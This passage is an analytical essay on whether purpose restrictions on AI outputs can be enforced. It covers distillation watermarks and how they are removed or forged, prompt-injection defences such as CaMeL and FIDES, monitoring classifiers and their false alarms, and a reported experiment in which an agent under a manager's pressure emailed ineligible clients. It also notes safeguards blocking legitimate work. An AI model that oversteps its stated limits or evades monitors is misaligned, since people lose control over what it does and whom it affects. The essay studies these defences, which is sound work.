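The EU's marking duty has the same limit because it is designed to prevent deception about whether content is artificial. Even the Code's optional logging provision covers only outputs, with no commitment to keep users' prompts, which would at least indicate something about what people wanted. Deployers have to label deepfakes and certain published texts on matters of public interest. A private discharge summary is neither, so the hospital does not have to label it.

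### Training on outputs

Most large providers forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. This is one restriction whose violation can leave a measurable trace, because it produces a new model that other people can examine. Whether such terms are legally binding is a separate question.

Distillation means training one model to imitate another's outputs. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested whether a watermark in the training text would be detectable in the resulting model. A watermark makes certain words more likely to follow certain phrases, and a model trained on enough marked text becomes slightly more likely to produce the same words. The researchers ran text through the suspect model and counted how often it predicted the words that the watermark's key would favour. With access to the model's weights, they could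 detect training on marked text even when it made up only 5% of the training data, and the probability of such a result arising by chance was less than 1 in 100,000.

The test works because the investigator can collect as much evidence as necessary. Suppose the suspect model picks favoured words 51% of the time instead of 50%. In 200 words, that means 102 instead of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. In 100,000 words, it means 51,000 instead of 50,000. Chance typically moves that count by only about 160, so it is unlikely to explain an excess of 1,000. An auditor examining a single patient's premium can't collect more data in this way.

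Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, found ways to remove the watermark a student model inherits, one of which kept most of what the model had learned. Failing to detect a watermark therefore doesn't rule out distillation, although detecting one is still evidence of it.

A positive result may also become harder to interpret. Claude's text has carried a watermark worldwide since the second half of 2026, and people post a lot of it online. A company that trains only on public web pages will include some of that text in its training data without having agreed to Anthropic's terms. To show a breach, Anthropic would need to find a stronger trace than ordinary web text would produce, and that baseline will rise as more of the web carries the watermark.

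Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) describe a preventive approach in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider keeps a small model to stand in for the imitator's. Whenever the main model chooses a word, the software estimates which candidates would make the stand-in worse if it trained on them, and shifts the probabilities towards those. On mathematics problems, student models that learned from the altered reasoning did much worse than those that learned from ordinary reasoning. Strengthening the effect also makes the main model less accurate for honest customers.

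This method also can't distinguish a competitor from anyone else. If the hospital wanted to train a small model to sort its letters, which a provider might allow, the altered text would spoil that model too. Technical means can check whether someone trained a model on the outputs, but whether they did so to compete is again a question of purpose.

### Evidence from accounts

So far, providers have based their public accusations mainly on how customers behave. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had some evidence of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, distilling its models. In February 2026, Google reported a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to extract the reasoning of its Gemini model.

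Anthropic published the most detailed figures the same month. It accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average is under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach, so a simple limit on each account would have missed most of the activity. Anthropic said it had connected the accounts through signs such as shared payment methods and synchronised traffic. Outsiders can't check these figures, and Anthropic was accusing its competitors, but the scale is plausible because distillation needs many examples.

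That need for volume is one reason the training ban is easier to police than "not for insurance pricing". An imitator has to query the provider's model thousands or millions of times, and each query adds to the evidence, whereas the insurer needs only one summary and never has to contact the provider. The imitator also usually wants to sell or publish its model, which lets the provider test it, while the insurer's pricing files stay private. Finally, the provider is the party harmed by imitation, and it holds the logs and the watermark key. In the insurer's case, the patient is harmed and the hospital sets the rule, but neither can see the evidence.

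### The cost of false accusations

Distillers are rare among a provider's customers, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, 100 of them belonging to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 95 distillers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so more than nine in ten flags will be wrong.

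The innocent customers affected would also tend to be those whose normal work resembles distillation. A hospital summarising 30,000 old records sends many nearly identical requests, perhaps from several accounts, which looks a lot like someone collecting training data. If the provider automatically suspends its access, doctors lose the tool they use to discharge patients. Slowing the hospital's requests and asking what it is doing would be safer, although a distiller can also claim to be summarising records.

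Watermarks can lead to false accusations. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that for under $50 an attacker could learn enough about some watermarking schemes to forge their marks. A forged mark could make a rival's text or training data appear to come from a particular provider. For an accusation as serious as illicit training or misuse of medical records, a detected mark is a reason to ask for logs and files, which the accuser would need before naming anyone.

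## Can an organisation enforce purposes inside its own systems?

An organisation that polices its own staff already has the logs and files that an outside accuser would have to request. If it also controls its databases, the programs that read them, and the calls to any AI model, it can check every step between a record and its use. Technical enforcement of purposes has its best track record in this setting, mainly at large internet companies.

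At the company that runs clinics and also sells health insurance, an employee could paste a summary into a spreadsheet to estimate future claims, and this would not appear in the log of requests to the model. But if the employee saves the spreadsheet on the company's own systems, the company may be able to trace the summary to that file.

### How flow labels work

A flow label is a tag on data, such as a permitted purpose, that software carries over to everything derived from that data. In the company's data warehouse, the central store that its analysts use, labels could work as follows:

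1. An engineer tags the table of discharge summaries PATIENT_CARE. A central file lists the purposes that this label allows, which are treatment and billing.
2. Every night, a job reads the table and writes a new one that counts the heart-failure patients in each postcode. The software works out that the new table depends on the old one and requires the same label on it.
3. A pricing job tries to read the new table. The software finds that the label doesn't allow pricing and blocks the job.

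If A(x) is the set of purposes allowed for a table x, a job with purpose p that reads tables x₁ to xₙ may run only if

p ∈ A(x₁) ∩ … ∩ A(xₙ)

The job's output may be used only for purposes in that intersection. An access list on the original table would not have covered the pricing job, which never accessed the summaries themselves.

Labels sometimes block harmless uses, as do the stricter rules that Schneider's monitors can enforce. For example, a pricing job may not read anything computed from a summary, even if reading it would not have changed the price.

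### Policy Zones at Meta

Meta (2024) described a system of this kind called Policy Zones. The company had previously relied on access lists and checks inside individual programs, which required it to store the data for each purpose separately and keep auditing its code as engineers changed it.

Meta (2025) explains how Policy Zones works in its data warehouse, using the label MESSAGING_DATA for details such as when a message was delivered. Most jobs there are written in SQL, a database language in which each query names the tables it reads and writes. A parser extracts those names, and a policy service checks the labels on the source and destination tables against the purpose of the job. If the policy allows the data flow, the service issues a signed token. The service that controls access to the tables uses this token to identify which reads passed the check.

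According to Meta, the system controls access to millions of datasets, analyses tens of millions of data flows a day and checks users' consent trillions of times an hour. Meta doesn't publish how many violations the system blocked or missed, but these figures do show that a very large company can check its queries as they run. The first versions were too slow for Meta's busiest systems, so engineers had to make them ten times as efficient.

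Introducing a new restriction takes a lot of human work. Engineers first find the relevant data, with help from a machine-learning classifier, and trace everything derived from it. Policy Zones then runs in a logging mode that reports violations without blocking them. For each violation, an engineer can label the destination, cut off the flow, or certify that the restricted data doesn't reach the destination. The system starts blocking only after this work is done. Meta reports that some requirements involved hundreds or thousands of engineers, and that connecting Policy Zones to its major systems took years.

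Meta spent some of that time on designs it later had to rework. *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three: passing policies automatically from one service to the next, using a single policy for every privacy requirement, and running all the checks at the data stores. The single policy caused trouble because data from several sources arrived with conflicting rules. Meta now gives each requirement its own simple label, which engineers can add or change independently.

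### Deciding when a label should come off

If labels only spread, they eventually cover data that nobody needs to protect. Engineers call this label creep. For example, a chart of total messages sent each day derives from messaging data but reveals nothing about any one person.

Meta handles this through reclassification, an approved exception that stops a label from spreading further. Depending on the label, the reason for the exception may be a privacy-preserving calculation, such as adding random noise to statistics, or a review by a human expert. Meta originally tried to write such distinctions into its policies, but engineers struggled to work out why the system had blocked a job. Meta then replaced those policies with flat labels and moved the difficult cases to reclassification.

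For the company with clinics, this means software can automatically keep PATIENT_CARE data within patient care, but a person has to decide whether the postcode table still counts as PATIENT_CARE data. It arguably doesn't for a city postcode with 400 heart-failure patients, but in a village with only one, the table may identify that patient.

The SQL parser also can't connect the inputs and outputs of some steps written in general-purpose programming languages. Meta calls these steps opaque operators, and where it can't yet track them, it goes back to keeping the data in separate silos.

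### Data Guard at LinkedIn

*Data Guard* (Tran, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at LinkedIn that hides forbidden data from a program without stopping the program. The paper's example is a table of members' education and employers, which both the advertising and job-search programs read. Each member chooses which of these facts each program may use. When the advertising program queries the table, Data Guard redirects it to a version with blanks wherever a member has refused consent for advertising. The job-search program gets a version with different blanks. Both versions have the same columns as the original, so programmers don't need to change their code.

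Each program gets its purpose from the account it runs under. This improves on purpose-based access control in which the requester states a purpose each time, because an engineer can't see more data by typing a different purpose. But the protection is only as precise as the accounts. If the clinics' scheduling program and the insurer's pricing program both ran under an account for "business analytics", Data Guard would treat them alike.

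LinkedIn uses Data Guard to enforce more than 110 policies for over 50 purposes. The system maintains about 13,000 filtered versions of some 4,000 tables and protects more than 20,000 table accesses a day. It has generated over 270,000 versions in total as labels and policies changed.

Checking consent took a lot of computation at first, because the obvious method compares every table with the settings of more than a billion members. Tran and colleagues instead compute a compressed list for each setting in advance. A list of 200 million members takes up about 134 megabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes if the same identifiers were stored as eight-byte numbers, so each machine can hold it in memory. LinkedIn refreshes the lists on a schedule based on its legal obligations, so when a member withdraws consent, the change takes effect only at the next refresh.

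The people who produce each table must label its contents. If they forget to label a column of diagnoses, no policy will match it and the system will leave it visible. Masking also works best on data with clear parts. Data Guard can remove one item from a list inside a single cell, which most earlier systems could not do. But a discharge summary is continuous prose, so unless someone has marked the sensitive passages, the software must show or hide the whole text.

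### Labels and language models

SQL code shows which columns a query copies into its result. A language model is about as opaque as an operator can be, because any word it writes may depend on anything in its input, including earlier messages and retrieved documents. As with sticky policies, the cautious approach is to apply every input's restrictions to the output.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's AI assistant about one patient's psychiatric note, which staff may use only for treatment. In the same conversation, she asks it to draft a letter to the billing office about a different patient. The note is still in the model's input, so the letter inherits the treatment-only label and the billing office can't open it. By the end of the day, almost everything the assistant writes will carry the strictest label on anything it has read. If it saves its answers and rereads them later, the restrictions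 will also spread to other conversations.

Starting a new conversation for each patient is a simple remedy, and probably the first one a hospital should adopt. It doesn't help when one task needs many documents. In that case, the hospital could run the model again without one of them and see whether the output changes. This requires an extra run for every document tested, and the result can be misleading. If two documents both mention heart failure, removing either one may leave the summary unchanged, so the test would wrongly indicate that neither was used, even though the diagnosis came from them.

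Meta applies its controls to what goes into and comes out of the model. According to Meta's *Scaling Privacy Infrastructure for GenAI Product Innovation* (2025), the company records which version of a language model a program calls, along with the input and the output. Its example is a pair of AI glasses that answer questions about the wearer's surroundings. Training on protected data from the glasses starts only if every dataset involved may be used for that purpose.

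In Meta's warehouse, trained models are labelled too. A spam filter trained on messaging data carries the MESSAGING_DATA label, and its "model type" records its business purpose. This works for a spam filter because it does one job. The type "general assistant" would give the software very little information about purpose, because an assistant can both draft a letter and estimate a claim.

Language models can also help check purposes. *Data Product MCP* (Tonnarelli, Scaramuzza and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that requests company data for a stated purpose. A second model compares the purpose with the data's terms of use, and the system checks the agent's query before running it. This could catch an agent that asks for more data than its stated purpose requires, though a false but plausible purpose would presumably still get through. The evidence so far is a qualitative survey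 of 16 experts, based on a demonstration, and it doesn't measure how often the checking model makes mistakes.

### Keeping the planner away from the data

Two designs from 2025 are meant to limit label creep in AI agents by controlling what each model reads. They mainly address prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document for an agent to obey.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a system that uses two language models. The first gets only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls. The second extracts facts from documents but can't call any tools. An interpreter runs the program and records, for each value, where it came from and who may receive it. It checks this record against a policy before every tool call.

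Suppose a clerk asks an agent to send a discharge summary to the family doctor named in the patient's file. The first model writes a program that finds the file, extracts the address and sends the summary. An instruction planted in the file can't add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without reading the file. The instruction could still cause the second model to extract the wrong address. The hospital would therefore need a policy that summaries may go only to registered medical practices, and the interpreter would check each address against that policy before sending anything.

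CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks with planted attacks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. It used a little under three times as many tokens. That is a modest loss for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the model resisting the attacks, although someone has to write the policies.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system closer to Meta's labels. FIDES tags every message and tool result by confidentiality and trustworthiness. A planning model that read everything would soon acquire the strictest tags and be unable to do much, so FIDES stores results in variables that the planner can pass to a tool without reading them. On the AgentDojo benchmark, this let the agent complete more tasks under enforced policies than one whose planner read everything. If the planner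 needs a fact from a document, a separate model can supply it in a restricted form, such as yes or no.

Short answers work well against prompt injection because a "yes" is too small to contain an instruction. They are much less useful for purpose restrictions, because a one-word answer to "Does this patient have heart failure?" still gives the insurer the information it wants. The hospital would have to keep the PATIENT_CARE label on the answer, however short it was.

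### Certificates for an agent's tools

Zhu and Wang propose certificates that restrict what an agent may do with its tools, whereas flow labels restrict data. Their system builds a short-lived certificate for each request from the user's own message. It ignores attachments, search results and the model's earlier answers, because an attacker might have written any of them. The certificate lists the allowed types of action, the records they apply to, limits on their effects and an expiry time.

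A server checks each proposed call against the certificate and can refuse it, ask the user to clarify, save a draft for review, require confirmation or carry it out. A certificate can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, so a mistake in it can't give the agent a power the organisation withheld. For a task such as finding duplicate records and deleting one, the server issues one certificate for the search and, after the user has chosen the record, another for the deletion.

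No unsafe action went beyond a draft, but the system accepted unsafe drafts in 40 of the 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests. In 24 of those 40, the agent had raised an amount above what the user requested, and the certificate's limits were too weak to stop it. In the other 16, a misleading tool description presented a deletion as the creation of a record.

The safety record is less impressive because the system completed none of the legitimate requests outright in 108 trials. It turned 36 into drafts for a person to review, and 67 failed because the models wrote invalid tool calls. The safety record may therefore partly reflect a general failure to complete requests. The trials also had no comparison group without certificates. In a scripted test of 176 tasks, the underlying gateway prevented every unsafe action without certificates, although it missed one of seven in a smaller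 test. This makes it hard to tell how much safety the certificates added in the trials with real models.

In a separate test, the models correctly identified the type of request 73% to 85% of the time, but which records it covered only 18% to 58% of the time. In a hospital, recognising a request to read a record is the easier task, but protecting patients depends on limiting access to the right patient's record.

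Zhu and Wang say a certificate is evidence for a decision about one action, "not proof that every downstream use of returned data satisfies a privacy purpose".

### An agent under pressure from its manager

Large companies can build elaborate controls, but a small clinic may give an agent access to the patient list and a one-line job description. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) tested a similar arrangement at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, had to email quarterly performance updates to clients. Recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have agreed to direct marketing. Only 14 of the 415 people in the database met all three conditions.

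In some runs, the agent's instructions included these conditions. In others, they said only that it "helps the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". A simulated manager then complained about the small number of recipients, at one point asking for "a serious number by end of day". None of the messages gave permission to contact anyone else.

| Conditions in the agent's instructions | Complaints from the manager | Runs with too wide a search | Runs that emailed ineligible people |
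|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Up to 3 | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Stated | Up to 6 | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Not stated | Up to 6 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Not stated at first, then four controls added | Up to 6 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The fair comparison is 13 runs with four, rather than the 13 with two in the paper's abstract, because those two came from the test with fewer complaints. The difference is still large. If stating the conditions had no effect, a gap at least as wide as 13 to four would arise by chance in only about one in 400 experiments.

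In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible and 131 had no demonstrable marketing consent. Marketing to people without consent can be a criminal offence in Hong Kong. But every email was accurate and properly written, so a compliance officer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

Voroshilov added four controls. The agent saw its purpose at every turn, the search tool refused any query without all three conditions, a log compared the authorised audience with the actual one, and a final check covered each email's recipients before sending. When he removed the restriction on the search tool, the agent searched too widely in 11 of 15 runs but never tried to email anyone ineligible. When he removed the purpose statement as well, the agent tried to email ineligible people between two and twelve times per run, and the final check blocked every attempt.

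He concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, but his results don't show this. The log doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and he tested the repeated purpose statement only in combination with the final check. Stating the conditions once, with no other control, failed in four of 15 runs. The search restriction and the final check are more dependable because they are ordinary software, so a frustrated manager can't get past them by arguing.

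These results come from one invented firm and one task, and Voroshilov has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong companies on AI governance. The failure rates may be quite different elsewhere. But the experiment shows how a purpose restriction can fail when an organisation has a rule and never tells the agent about it.

It also shows that enforcement depends on accurate records. Even without pressure from the manager, between one and five recipients per run were people whose eligibility the firm couldn't prove, because they had duplicate entries that conflicted. The agent had followed its instructions correctly, but the consent field, which was in effect a flow label, was wrong.

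### What the hospital can guarantee

A hospital could combine these methods without Meta's resources, since it has far fewer systems to connect. It would label patient records for treatment and billing, run its AI assistant under an account used only for treatment, and start a new conversation for each patient. Every summary the assistant saved would inherit the record's label. If the assistant could use tools, ordinary software would limit its searches to the doctor's own patients and check the recipient before any data was sent outside the hospital.

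With those controls in place, the hospital could guarantee that no program running for another purpose reads a summary or anything computed from one, including copies, extracts and tables that the summary's author never knew about. The guarantee requires correct labels, accounts whose stated purposes are accurate, and no route to the data that bypasses the checks. Of the methods so far, this comes closest to enforcing a purpose by prevention. It works because the hospital checks which program is running instead of what someone intends.

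The guarantee constrains the hospital's staff and software much more than the hospital itself, because whoever controls the central file can add "pricing" to the list of permitted purposes. Meta limits who may create, attach or remove a label, which makes an unnoticed change harder, but the company as a whole can still change its policy. A patient or an AI provider who wants to rely on the labels therefore needs an auditor who can inspect the file and its history.

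Staff can also retype what they read into an unlabelled document. The hospital could run a classifier over its files, much as Meta does to find unlabelled data, and would probably catch some of these notes. It can't check private phones or corridor conversations this way.

The clerk can send the summary to the insurer without any such trick. The export is to support a bill, so the software checks that the label allows billing and correctly lets the transfer go ahead. After that, the hospital's labels have no effect unless the insurer chooses to apply them.

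## Can a provider stop undeclared uses at the model's interface?

A provider that hosts its own model receives every request, so it can refuse the request, filter the answer or close the account. These controls only cover uses that involve the model. An underwriter who reads the hospital's summary and raises a premium sends the provider no request. If the insurer pastes the summary into its own account and asks the model to calculate a premium, the provider receives the request but has little reason to refuse it, because insurers may be legitimate customers and the provider doesn't know what conditions the hospital attached to the text.

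The provider has a better chance of stopping undeclared uses by the company that runs clinics and also sells health insurance. That company declared that its staff would use the model only for patient care. If an employee asks the model to estimate a patient's future insurance claims, the provider has both the declaration and the request that contradicts it.

Providers have six main kinds of control at the interface. Most act on content or on the user, which providers treat as evidence of purpose.

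| Control | Acts on | How purpose enters |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Content | The user states it or gives it away |
| The deployer's instructions | Content, mainly the type of task | The deployer translates its declared use into permitted tasks |
| Input and output classifiers | Content | Some content is more common among people with bad purposes |
| Account monitoring | Person | A pattern emerges over many requests |
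| Identity checks | Person | It doesn't |
| Verified access | Person | The applicant declares it on a form |

### Refusals and unverified claims

Developers train models to decline some requests or answer them more safely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests in seven languages and 16 policy areas, run without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic adds in production. With no special instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests. It refused none of the benign requests on sensitive subjects. Anthropic graded strictly, and many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged the user but included too much practical detail.

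These are good results for content rules, but they are weaker evidence about purpose restrictions, which mostly concern requests that are harmless in themselves. "Estimate this patient's health costs for the next five years" could come from a hospital planner or an underwriter, and a model trained to refuse the request would refuse both.

A model can take account of a purpose the user states, but it can't check whether the user is telling the truth. Unverified claims still affect its behaviour. Anthropic found that one model accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. That model was also slightly more willing than an earlier model to speak as an extremist when the user presented this as an academic or historical exercise.

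The model may have reason to consider such claims. A nurse who asks about a dangerous dose needs a fuller answer than a curious teenager, and most people who say they are nurses probably are. But a rule that depends on the claim restrains only people who are unwilling to lie. If users log in with hospital accounts, the hospital can verify that they are all clinical staff and tell the model so. This is more reliable than users' own claims, although the model still can't verify it.

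Longer conversations provide more evidence of a user's purpose, but sometimes only after the model has written messages that a later refusal can't take back. In one set of tests, simulated users gradually revealed that they wanted to run a deceptive influence campaign. The model helped with ordinary social media messaging but declined to create the posting schedule and account histories that would have disguised the accounts as independent people. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

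### The deployer's instructions

A deployer can narrow what the model does through a system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before every conversation. The hospital might instruct the model to write discharge summaries from the supplied record and decline all other requests. This turns a declared use into a rule about tasks, which the model can apply to the text it receives.

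System prompts can have a large effect. On Anthropic's own website, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, the share of harmless responses to harmful requests rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, so failures fell from about 53 per 1,000 requests to about five. In long conversations that tested child safety, the share of appropriate behaviour rose from 84% to 100%. The model also wrongly refused slightly more benign requests, about three in 1,000 instead of none.

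A hospital's own instructions may not work as well. Anthropic's instructions reinforced rules that the model had already learned in training, but its training gives it no reason to refuse a request for a cost estimate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints. However, the agent in Voroshilov's experiment, which ran on a different model, sometimes broke its stated conditions after a simulated manager complained. Hospital staff who want the model to do something else may also pressure it.

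Ambiguous tasks are even harder. Suppose that instead of requesting a cost estimate, the employee asks the model to add a paragraph on the care the patient will probably need over the next five years. Such a paragraph belongs in many discharge summaries, so a model that followed the hospital's instructions perfectly would write it, even though it contains most of what an underwriter needs.

### Classifiers

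A classifier is a separate program that examines the request, the answer or both, and flags material of a certain kind. Anthropic's protection against cyberattacks has two stages. A small detector called a probe first reads the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and picks out conversations related to cybersecurity. A second language model then examines those conversations, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the request. On most of Anthropic's services, an older, less capable model then answers the blocked request.

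The policy behind the classifier uses content as a proxy for purpose. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for security flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which customers usually receive it. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often don't. This is a sensible guess, but Anthropic acknowledges that the policy also blocks some people who examine compiled programs for good reasons.

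The classifier flagged essentially every example in Anthropic's own set of harmful cyber requests. In outside testing, the security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker that tried to get useful information for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions. It succeeded with only two, both dual-use. Another company, 10a Labs, sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that could serve as a weapon. But like any filter that judges one request at a time, the classifier can miss a forbidden use that someone splits into harmless-looking requests.

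The main drawback of these safeguards has been that they block legitimate work. When the first Fable model came out in June 2026, Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests and triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. In August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Anthropic still blocked dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where many legitimate researchers have the same questions as a poisoner.

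In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which he judged "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the same passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he added that Anthropic had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Anthropic gave up sales by pausing releases, so it evidently doesn't think its filters are good enough even for the dangerous content they were built to catch.

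A provider could also build a classifier for declared uses by giving a small language model the hospital's declaration and each conversation, and having it check whether the two are consistent. This would catch an employee who openly asks for an insurance estimate, but it would miss the paragraph on future care. The classifier would also have to examine every conversation the hospital had, because a purpose restriction has no topic like "related to cybersecurity" to narrow the search.

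### Identity checks and verified access

For a few sensitive fields, providers now check the customer instead of trying to judge every request by its content. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone may use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations with beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Access to the model's help in these fields therefore depends on who the customer is as well as on the content of the request.

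OpenAI's equivalent for security work, Daybreak Access, has two tiers, Blue and Red. Access covers an approved organisation or workspace and a particular project, so a company can keep its security research separate from the rest of its work. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individual applicants show a government ID and go through the kind of identity check that banks use for new customers. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Members who don't comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to the standard level of access.

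The ID shows who applied, and the passkey makes it harder for someone else to use the account, but neither shows what the researcher will do with an answer. An honest security tester and one who sells flaws to criminals can hold the same documents and ask the same questions.

The application form that accompanies OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* asks organisations how they intend to use the programme, and their answers become part of the contract. Like the promise that a trust authority collects before releasing a key, these answers make a later breach harder to excuse but do not help anyone detect it.

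Verified access still helps. Someone who has verified their identity with OpenAI using a passport has more to lose than someone with a disposable email address, so the same chance of detection deters them more. Vetting should also remove some of the people most likely to cause harm, which makes it reasonable to allow the rest more freedom. It suits security research because there are a limited number of qualified people and many work for known companies. It would be much harder to justify for health insurance pricing, because the provider would have to vet everyone who might paste a medical summary into a chat window.

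### Why most alarms are false

Monitoring has to find rare abuse among a very large number of ordinary conversations. In a hypothetical example, a provider handles 10 million conversations, of which 1 in 10,000 is abusive. Its classifier is a good one, detecting 99% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others.

If 1,000 of 10 million conversations are abusive, a classifier that catches 99% of them flags 990. If it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, that adds about 10,000 false flags, and only about 9% of all its flags are correct. A provider has the same problem when it looks for customers who train models on its outputs.

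Detecting more abuse would barely help. Even if a classifier caught all 1,000 abusive conversations, only 9% of the conversations it flagged would be abusive. Cutting the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to about 50%, which explains why providers work so hard to reduce false alarms even when their classifiers already catch nearly all abuse in tests.

How a provider should respond to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be correct. Sending the request to a weaker model does little harm to an innocent customer, so a provider can reasonably do it even when most flags are wrong, but closing the hospital's account on the same evidence would be reckless.

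Human reviewers can remove many of the mistakes. Suppose they confirm 90% of the abusive conversations and wrongly confirm 5% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Abusive | Innocent | Share that is abusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 0.01% |
| After the classifier | 990 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| After human review | 891 | about 500 | 64% |

At five minutes each, the reviews would take about 916 hours. If the 10 million conversations were one day's traffic, the provider would need around 115 full-time reviewers. Over a third of the people the reviewers accused would still be innocent.

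The reviewers' accuracy also depends on what the conversation reveals. A reviewer can recognise a request for malware better than a classifier can, but one who reads "summarise this record" has no more evidence of the employee's purpose than the classifier had, and would have to guess or ask.

A provider can identify abusers much more accurately by using account history. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with 20 each, and 50 of those accounts are responsible for all the abuse. If the provider investigates only accounts with three or more flags, it will find nearly all 50. An innocent account has about a one in a million chance of getting three false flags, so the provider would expect to investigate fewer than one innocent account.

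That calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms occur at random. A toxicology department asks about poisons every day, and if one of its requests triggers the classifier, many others will too. The accounts with the most flags may therefore include many specialists. A person who knows the customer can often resolve these cases quickly, and verified access resolves some of them in advance.

Account history also helps only against repeated misuse from the same account. If the same 1,000 abusive conversations came from 1,000 different accounts, the three-flag rule would miss nearly all of them. It would probably also miss someone who needs only one summary to set one premium.

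### What filtering can't guarantee

Theoretical work gives reasons to doubt that any filter could catch every prohibited output. In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues concluded that if a model can follow arbitrary instructions and write programs, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the meaning of its output is permissible. They also argued that a ban on certain outputs can fail because people can combine permitted outputs into a banned one.

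*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives related results for filters with limited computing power. Its main theorem shows that, for some models, no filter on requests can distinguish harmful requests from innocent ones if the filter runs much faster than the model and can't fully inspect the model's workings. The theorem also assumes that there are certain cryptographic puzzles nobody can solve quickly.

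In a second theorem, Ball and colleagues prove that for some models and some definitions of harm, no efficient filter on the model's answers can distinguish harmful ones from safe ones. The proof relies on the same kind of puzzle, but the filter may use more computing power than the model. Their example is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. An insurer's pricing plan could easily fit that description.

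Both theorems show that filtering fails for some possible models, but they don't show that it fails for the models in use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models in their main proof behave in a contrived way. They argue that safety has to come partly from inside the model. Anthropic's probe is a step in that direction because it reads internal activations, although nobody has proved that such a probe is sufficient.

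The theorems concern whether a filter can detect requests or answers that are themselves harmful. Purpose restrictions pose a simpler problem, which does not depend on cryptography. The heart-failure sentence is the same text for the cardiologist and the underwriter, so a filter cannot distinguish the two uses by examining the text.

### The privacy cost of looking harder

To learn more about purpose, a provider has to keep conversations and compare them. But many business customers have paid for zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. This arrangement is attractive to hospitals, banks and law firms.

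Anthropic no longer offers zero data retention for its most capable models. *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* says that since June 2026, customers of those models have had to accept 30 days' retention on every platform, even if they previously had zero-retention workspaces. The stated reason is that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. For example, a person may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work, and an espionage campaign may look like ordinary programming until someone views the requests together.

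Under the policy, Anthropic's staff may open a stored conversation only if the system flags it for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. A small group of approved reviewers reads these conversations with tools that prevent copying, and a log they can't alter records each time they open one. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless an investigation or a legal duty requires keeping it.

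These limits are reasonable, but they also restrict what the provider can learn about purpose. An employee who uses a clinical assistant to estimate insurance claims has broken the company's declaration, but probably hasn't done anything Anthropic would class as potential serious harm. Anthropic would delete the conversation after 30 days without anyone having read it. To enforce the declared use, Anthropic would have to extend its grounds for review to ordinary medical and commercial conversations.

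In the earlier example, reviewers would read about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 990 abusive ones. If the customers were hospitals, many of the innocent conversations would contain a patient's diagnosis, and the patient would have had no say in whether reviewers read it. It would be odd to protect patients from an insurer's misuse of their records by showing those records to the provider's reviewers.

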